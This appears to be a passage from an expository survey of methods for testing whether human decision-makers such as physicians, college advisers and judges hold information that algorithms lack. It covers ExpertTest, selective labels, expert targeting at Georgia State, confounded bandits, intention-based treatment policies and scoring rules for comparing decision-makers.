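Collina and colleagues describe a case in which exchanging forecasts fails completely. Alice and Bob each hold one random bit, and the outcome is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Alice can't predict the outcome from her bit alone, so she always forecasts 50%, and so does Bob. They agree at once and further rounds reveal nothing, even though anyone who saw both bits would know the outcome.

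The weak learning condition fails here if the joint models include one that computes this sum. Such a model cuts the squared error from 0.25 to zero, although neither party alone can do better than predicting 50%. If the joint models are all linear, the guarantee still holds, but only because no linear model can do better either.

Suppose Alice is an algorithm whose bit is the recorded data X, and Bob is a physician whose bit is the hidden information U. The physician's forecast Ŷ never varies, so Y ⟂ Ŷ | X holds and no test on the forecasts can detect anything. Deferral, regression on the forecast and calibration to the physician's confidence don't improve the predictions either. In that sense, the conjectured connection between detecting hidden information and building a tool that uses it still holds, since both are impossible. But the physician has information that would remove all the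 error, so the connection can apply only to information in the human's reports.

The remedy is to ask the physician for an observation instead of a forecast. If Ŷ is the physician's bit itself, this is the earlier example with Y = XU and Ŷ = U, except that the bits are coded differently. Combining Ŷ with X then removes all the error, although ExpertTest with squared error can miss the relationship. In a hospital, this might mean asking whether the patient takes blood thinners as well as how worried the physician is, though someone must first think to ask about blood thinners.

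*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) studies how to find out what the parties should tell each other. It generalises the two-bit example. Suppose two parties each hold a random number from 0 to 99 and have to name the last two digits of the sum. A correct answer earns a slightly higher reward when it is 0, so both recommend 0 from the start, and exchanging recommendations never changes their minds. They are right 1% of the time, although they could reveal their numbers with seven bits each.

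Bedaywi and colleagues prove that a short, useful exchange of messages always exists if the weak learning condition holds. Such an exchange can also exist when the condition fails, as in the example with two bits, where one bit from each party is enough. Whenever a short, useful exchange exists, their algorithm finds one that is nearly as useful, even if the best messages are not forecasts. The exchange it finds can be exponentially longer than the shortest one. They show that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always avoid this when decisions have to be perfect.

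The algorithm requires the joint distribution of the two parties' observations, and its running time grows with the number of possible observations for each party. That number is enormous when an observation is a detailed patient record.

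## When the decision changes the outcome

A weather forecaster can't change the weather, but a physician who admits a patient may prevent the harm the physician predicted. ExpertTest checks whether decisions and outcomes are related among people with the same record. When the decision is also an action, that relationship can come from what the decision-maker knew or from the action's effect on the outcome.

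Suppose a college adviser tosses a coin to decide which students to send to a tutor, and tutoring works. Among students with identical records, those who see the tutor then get better grades. With enough pairs, ExpertTest will reject conditional independence, even though the adviser has no hidden information.

### Help that looks harmful

An adviser who has hidden information can make effective help look harmful. Suppose 1,000 students have the same record, but 200 of them have a family crisis that the record doesn't show. Without help, 40% of the students in crisis and 90% of the others stay enrolled. Help raises the figure to 60% for students in crisis and makes no difference to the others. The adviser learns about most of the crises in conversation and helps 160 of the students in crisis and 80 of the others.

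| Students | In crisis | Not in crisis | Number who stay | Share who stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | 160 | 80 | 96 + 72 = 168 | 70% |
| Not helped | 40 | 720 | 16 + 648 = 664 | 87% |

The help kept 32 students who would otherwise have left, but comparing the two rows could suggest that it drives students away. If the adviser had picked 240 students at random, the help would have kept only about 10, yet the helped students would have stayed more often than the rest (84% against 80%). This comparison makes the help look worse when the adviser is better at picking students who are likely to leave.

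The two influences can also cancel out. If help raised the chance of staying from 40% to 86% for students in crisis, about 87% of the students in each row would stay. ExpertTest would detect nothing, even though the adviser was well informed and the help was very effective.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The university in this example records whether each student stayed, but in other settings the decision determines whether there is any outcome to record. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so a court learns only how the defendants it released behave. Researchers call this the "selective labels" problem, a term from a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, where a label is a recorded outcome from which an algorithm learns. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when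 humans make the decisions*, attributes the problem to the data coming from the same decision system that people want to improve.

Suppose 1,000 defendants have the same record. A judge talks to each of them and releases the 500 who seem reliable, and 10% of those miss their court date. An algorithm trained on these outcomes would assign a risk of 10% to everyone with this record. But if 40% of the other 500 would have missed court, the risk for the whole group is 25%. The data show only that this risk is between 5%, if none of the detained defendants would have missed court, and 55%, if all of them would have.

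ExpertTest doesn't work here, just as it doesn't work for a lender's approvals and refusals, because one outcome is missing whenever the two decisions in a pair differ. The study of emergency physicians limited this problem by counting return visits.

Analysts often assume that outcomes are "missing at random", meaning that among people with the same record, those whose outcomes are missing have the same risk as those whose outcomes are known. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show that under this assumption one can estimate the best available trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. In the bail example, though, this means assuming that the judge has no hidden information, which the court's data can't confirm. Liu and colleagues therefore also consider every possible set of missing outcomes. In some cases they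 can construct an alternative to the current algorithm that is more accurate for each of two groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

Differences between decision-makers can partly make up for the missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that one decision-maker might have released a person whom another detained. For example, a court might assign cases at random, and a more lenient judge might release 900 of 1,000 similar defendants, 210 of whom miss court. If all 1,000 had been released, between 21% and 31% would have missed court.

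Selective labels are also a problem for deferral systems. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that nobody can measure how accurate the human or the algorithm is on cases without outcomes.

*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) distinguishes selective labels from two problems that can accompany them: decisions may change outcomes, and unrecorded factors may influence decisions. College advising has both problems even when every outcome is recorded.

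### College advisers at Georgia State University

Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues studied a real advising programme in *Discretion in the Loop*. A trial at Georgia State University randomly assigned 1,037 first-year students to either ordinary advising or a more intensive programme with an early-warning algorithm and regular reviews of their degree plans. After six years, the graduation rate was 7% higher among the 520 students in the intensive programme, a statistically significant difference. The trial showed that the programme worked at this university, but not whether the algorithm, the advisers' judgement or the extra attention was responsible. None of the ten other institutions in the trial found a significant benefit.

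Five advisers logged 5,269 meetings with the 520 students and noted which of 20 standard actions they took in each. Schechtman and colleagues call an action "expertly targeted" if it meets three conditions. Let u be a piece of hidden information about the student, such as a family crisis:

- Effective: for a student with u, the action raises the chance of a good outcome.
- Targeted: u makes the adviser more likely to take the action.
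- Heterogeneous: the action raises the chance of a good outcome by more with u than without it.

The help in the earlier example meets all three conditions. It raises the chance of staying from 40% to 60% for students in crisis, the adviser gives it to 80% of them but only 10% of the others, and the others gain nothing from it.

But no amount of data on records, actions and outcomes can establish that an action is expertly targeted. Schechtman and colleagues prove this by constructing two causal models that produce identical data, only one of which contains expert targeting. For example, the table of 1,000 students would look the same if the adviser had picked 240 students at random and the help had lowered everyone's chance of staying from 87% to 70%.

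Conditional dependence between actions and outcomes shows only that the action changes the outcome for some students, that hidden information influences the adviser's actions, or both. Conversely, expert targeting always produces conditional dependence unless the two influences cancel exactly. Schechtman and colleagues consider exact cancellation rare, but in a study of a few hundred students, near-cancellation would be enough to hide the dependence.

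They adapted ExpertTest to look for actions associated with either better or worse outcomes, and applied it to 424 students with complete records and their 3,507 meetings. The outcomes were a grade average of at least 3.5 in the same term and enrolment in the next one. After a correction for testing 20 actions in two directions, five actions had p-values below 0.05:

| Adviser's action | Outcome | Students who received it did | Adjusted p-value |
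|---|---|---|---|
| Developing a degree plan | Grades | Better | 0.040 |
| Telling the student to make an appointment | Grades | Worse | 0.040 |
| Correcting the student's course schedule | Grades | Worse | 0.050 |
| Raising problems with progress towards the degree | Grades | Worse | 0.050 |
| Recommending a course schedule | Enrolment | Better | 0.040 |

First-year actions had no significant relationship with whether students were still enrolled, or had graduated, after four years.

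These five actions made up 5,615 of the 8,385 that the advisers took, so the paper estimates that two in three were "plausibly" expertly targeted. This counts every use of the five actions, but a significant result doesn't mean that the adviser used hidden information each time. For example, advisers recommended a schedule to most students by default, so any expertise must be in the schedule's contents, which the test did not examine.

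The result also depends on the choice of X, which included the term and what the university knew about each student at enrolment, except race and ethnicity. X left out grades from earlier terms, although the university had them. An adviser who warned students after a bad term would therefore seem to have hidden information, even though any algorithm with access to transcripts could use it. Because students' enrolment data never change, the test may also have paired the same two students term after term, in which case the pairs are not fully independent evidence.

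The advisers' notes show more clearly what they knew. One adviser planned a schedule with classrooms close together for a student whose health made walking difficult. Another noted that a student had no permanent home. Such notes support the view that three of the actions were associated with worse grades because advisers used them with students who were already struggling.

Some of this information was not very hidden, though. Of the 166 reasons the researchers found in the notes for telling students to make an appointment, 109 concerned low engagement, usually a missed appointment or a failure to book one, which a scheduling system could record. Schechtman and colleagues also acknowledge that students who ask for help with next term's schedule probably intend to come back anyway, which may explain the link between recommending a schedule and enrolment.

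The notes are good evidence that the advisers used what they learned from students, but we can't tell from the notes whether the actions helped. Finding that out requires varying the actions.

### A choice as a clue

In causal inference, hidden information that influences both a decision and its outcome is called an unmeasured confounder. Researchers usually remove its influence by assigning decisions at random. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) showed that random assignment can discard useful information, because what a person was about to choose is a clue to the confounder.

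In their example, a casino has two slot machines. Which one attracts a player depends on whether the player is drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking. The machines can detect both, and they pay less to players who follow their inclination:

| Player | Chance of winning on the machine the player prefers | Chance of winning on the other machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sober | 10% | 50% |
| Drunk | 20% | 40% |
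| Average | 15% | 45% |

The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%. Inspectors send players to machines at random, find that each machine pays out 30% of the time, and approve them. In ordinary play, each machine pays out only 15% of the time. Neither set of data favours one machine over the other, but players could win 45% of the time by always going against their inclination.

ExpertTest would detect nothing in the records of ordinary play, because people win 15% of the time whichever machine they choose, but a policy that uses their choices can triple that rate.

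We can work out the 45% by combining the two sets of data. Half the players prefer the first machine, and it pays them 15% of the time. It pays 30% on average when players arrive at random, so it must pay the other half 45%. In general, let Y₁ be the outcome if a person gets option 1, whatever they intended. Then

E(Y₁ | intends 2) = [E(Y₁) − P(intends 1) × E(Y | chose 1)] / P(intends 2)

The experiment supplies E(Y₁), and records of ordinary choices supply the rest.

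Bareinboim and colleagues simulated runs of 1,000 plays. Thompson sampling, a standard method for learning which option pays best, won about 150 fewer plays per run than the best possible choices would have. A version that took account of the player's intention fell short by about 11 wins, and one that also started with the records of ordinary play fell short by about 1. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach to series of decisions.

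### Policies that use intended decisions

*Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet, 2024) develops the same idea for medicine. Before each treatment decision, the doctor states what they intend to do. A policy then chooses the treatment with the best expected outcome given both the record and the intention. Ideally, such a policy does at least as well as the best policy based on the record alone, because it could ignore the intention, and at least as well as current practice, because it could always follow the intention.

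This is a causal version of the link between detecting hidden information and using it. If a policy that uses both the record and the doctor's intended treatment does better than the best policy based on the record alone, the doctor's decisions must reflect hidden information. But the decisions can reflect hidden information without improving the policy, because that information may not change which treatment is best. For example, if help for the 1,000 students were free, the university should help all of them whatever the adviser thinks.

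But suppose the university can afford help only where it raises the chance of staying by at least 5 percentage points:

| Students | Stay without help | Stay with help | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser intends to help (240) | 57% | 70% | 13 points |
| Adviser does not intend to help (760) | 87% | 88% | 1 point |
| All (1,000) | 80% | 84% | 4 points |

A policy based on the record alone would give help to nobody, because the average gain is only 4 points. If the policy also uses the adviser's intention, the best policy is to do what the adviser intends. Ordinary records contain the 70% and the 87%. A trial that gave help at random would supply the two averages in the last row, and the formula above would then give the 57% and the 88%.

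Stensrud and colleagues show that the best policy for each kind of record is always to follow the algorithm, follow the human's intention, or do the opposite of what the human intends. Their example of doing the opposite comes from the nineteenth-century maternity wards where Ignaz Semmelweis worked. Women at risk of complications went to prestigious teaching wards, where more of them died of childbed fever because doctors came from autopsies without washing their hands.

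They also applied the method to 13,011 patients at 48 British hospitals, to study whether prompt admission to intensive care improved survival over seven days. They had no randomised trial, so they relied on differences in how full the intensive care units were, assuming that fullness affected survival only by changing who was admitted promptly.

| Policy | Estimated survival | 95% confidence interval |
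|---|---|---|
| Doctors' actual decisions | 86% | 85% to 86% |
| Best policy from the record | 93% | 40% to 100% |
| Best policy from the record and the doctor's intention | 97% | 77% to 100% |
| The same, also using how full the unit was | 98% | 77% to 100% |

The intervals are far too wide to show that any of these policies would beat the doctors. The last row illustrates how circumstances can make an intention more informative. If a doctor admits nearly everyone on quiet days but only the sickest patients on busy days, an admission on a busy day is stronger evidence that the patient is very sick.

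The guarantees also assume that people form their intentions as they did when the data were collected. A doctor who learns that the policy usually reverses their choice may start choosing differently, and the policy would then reverse good decisions.

### The experiment that is missing

For a single decision, a "patient preference trial" supplies both the records of ordinary choices and the experimental averages that are needed. Researchers randomly assign people to treatment, to no treatment, or to whichever they or their doctor would choose. The first two groups provide the averages, and the third provides the records. If the researchers also ask what each person or their doctor would choose before assigning them, they can treat the answer as one more recorded feature and don't need the formula.

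At Georgia State, this would mean asking advisers whom they intended to help and then sometimes overruling them at random. The actual trial assigned students to programmes, so it can't show the effect of any particular action. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) objects that overruling a patient's or doctor's decision is often impossible or unethical. The same objection would apply to withholding help from a student whom an adviser believes is in crisis.

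A series of decisions is harder because, once an algorithm is in charge, doctors have little reason to think about what they would have done, and their stated intentions may become unreliable if the algorithm often contradicts them. Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026), in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, therefore propose following the human up to some point, which can differ between patients, and then switching permanently to an algorithm, which can still use the human's earlier choices. They cite a 1998 trial of blood-thinning drugs that came close to this. For 79% of the patients in the computer-dosing group, doctors chose the doses for the first three weeks, until the computer had enough history for the doctors to trust it.

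Finding the best time to switch requires data on patients who followed their doctor at first and then received treatments at random. Neither the usual randomised trial nor records of ordinary care include such patients. Laurendeau and colleagues show that a trial can include them by moving a random selection of patients out of ordinary care at each stage. With two yes-or-no decisions, this takes seven groups of patients instead of the usual four.

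### Telling which decision-maker knows more

Someone may only want to know which of two decision-makers is better informed. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies a decision-maker and a rival adviser who repeatedly choose between the same options. An observer sees both choices but only the result of the decision-maker's choice. Either the decision-maker or the adviser knows everything the other knows and more, and each cares only about being picked as the better informed.

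If the decision-maker and the adviser choose at the same time, a simple scoring rule identifies which of them is right in the long run. With two options, the decision-maker gains points equal to the payoff when their choices match and loses that many when they differ. The adviser wants the decision-maker to lose points. The decision-maker wins if the average score is zero or more.

To avoid losing points on average, the decision-maker has to choose at random, picking option 1 with probability e₂/(e₁ + e₂), where e₁ and e₂ are the expected payoffs. A decision-maker who knows at least as much as the adviser can always work out this probability. A better informed adviser can tell when the decision-maker is using the wrong probability and exploit the error, which pushes the decision-maker's average score below zero.

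The drawback is that the decision-maker picks the better option less often. If both parties know that the options have payoffs of 9 and 1, the decision-maker takes the better one only a tenth of the time and gets 1.8 on average, compared with 5 from tossing a coin. Babichenko proves that with two options, no scoring rule that identifies the better informed party can guarantee the decision-maker more than half of the payoff they could have had. If one party sees the other's choice before choosing, as when the opposition responds to a government, no scoring rule works in general.

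An observer may be unable to tell apart people who each make the best choice they can. Suppose a safe option pays 2 and a risky one pays 1 or 3, and a decision-maker and an adviser disagree only when the decision-maker plays safe and the adviser recommends the risk. The adviser was right if the risky option would have paid 3 in 80% of these cases, but the decision-maker was right if it would have done so in only 40%. The observer never sees what the risky option would have paid in these cases, and Babichenko constructs two such situations with identical records. A hospital faces the same difficulty when it compares doctors' decisions with recommendations the doctors did not follow.

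The observer can reduce the loss by holding the contest only occasionally, in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and rewarding the decision-maker for good results the rest of the time. This loses almost nothing in the long run and can identify the better informed party with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The observer can also ask both parties to forecast the result of the option that the decision-maker takes. The better informed party will have the lower squared error, and the observer doesn't need results from options that nobody took.

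These solutions still assume that one party has all the information the other has. A physician and an algorithm usually each have information that the other lacks, so a lower squared error would show whose forecasts were better, but the other's forecasts could still add information.
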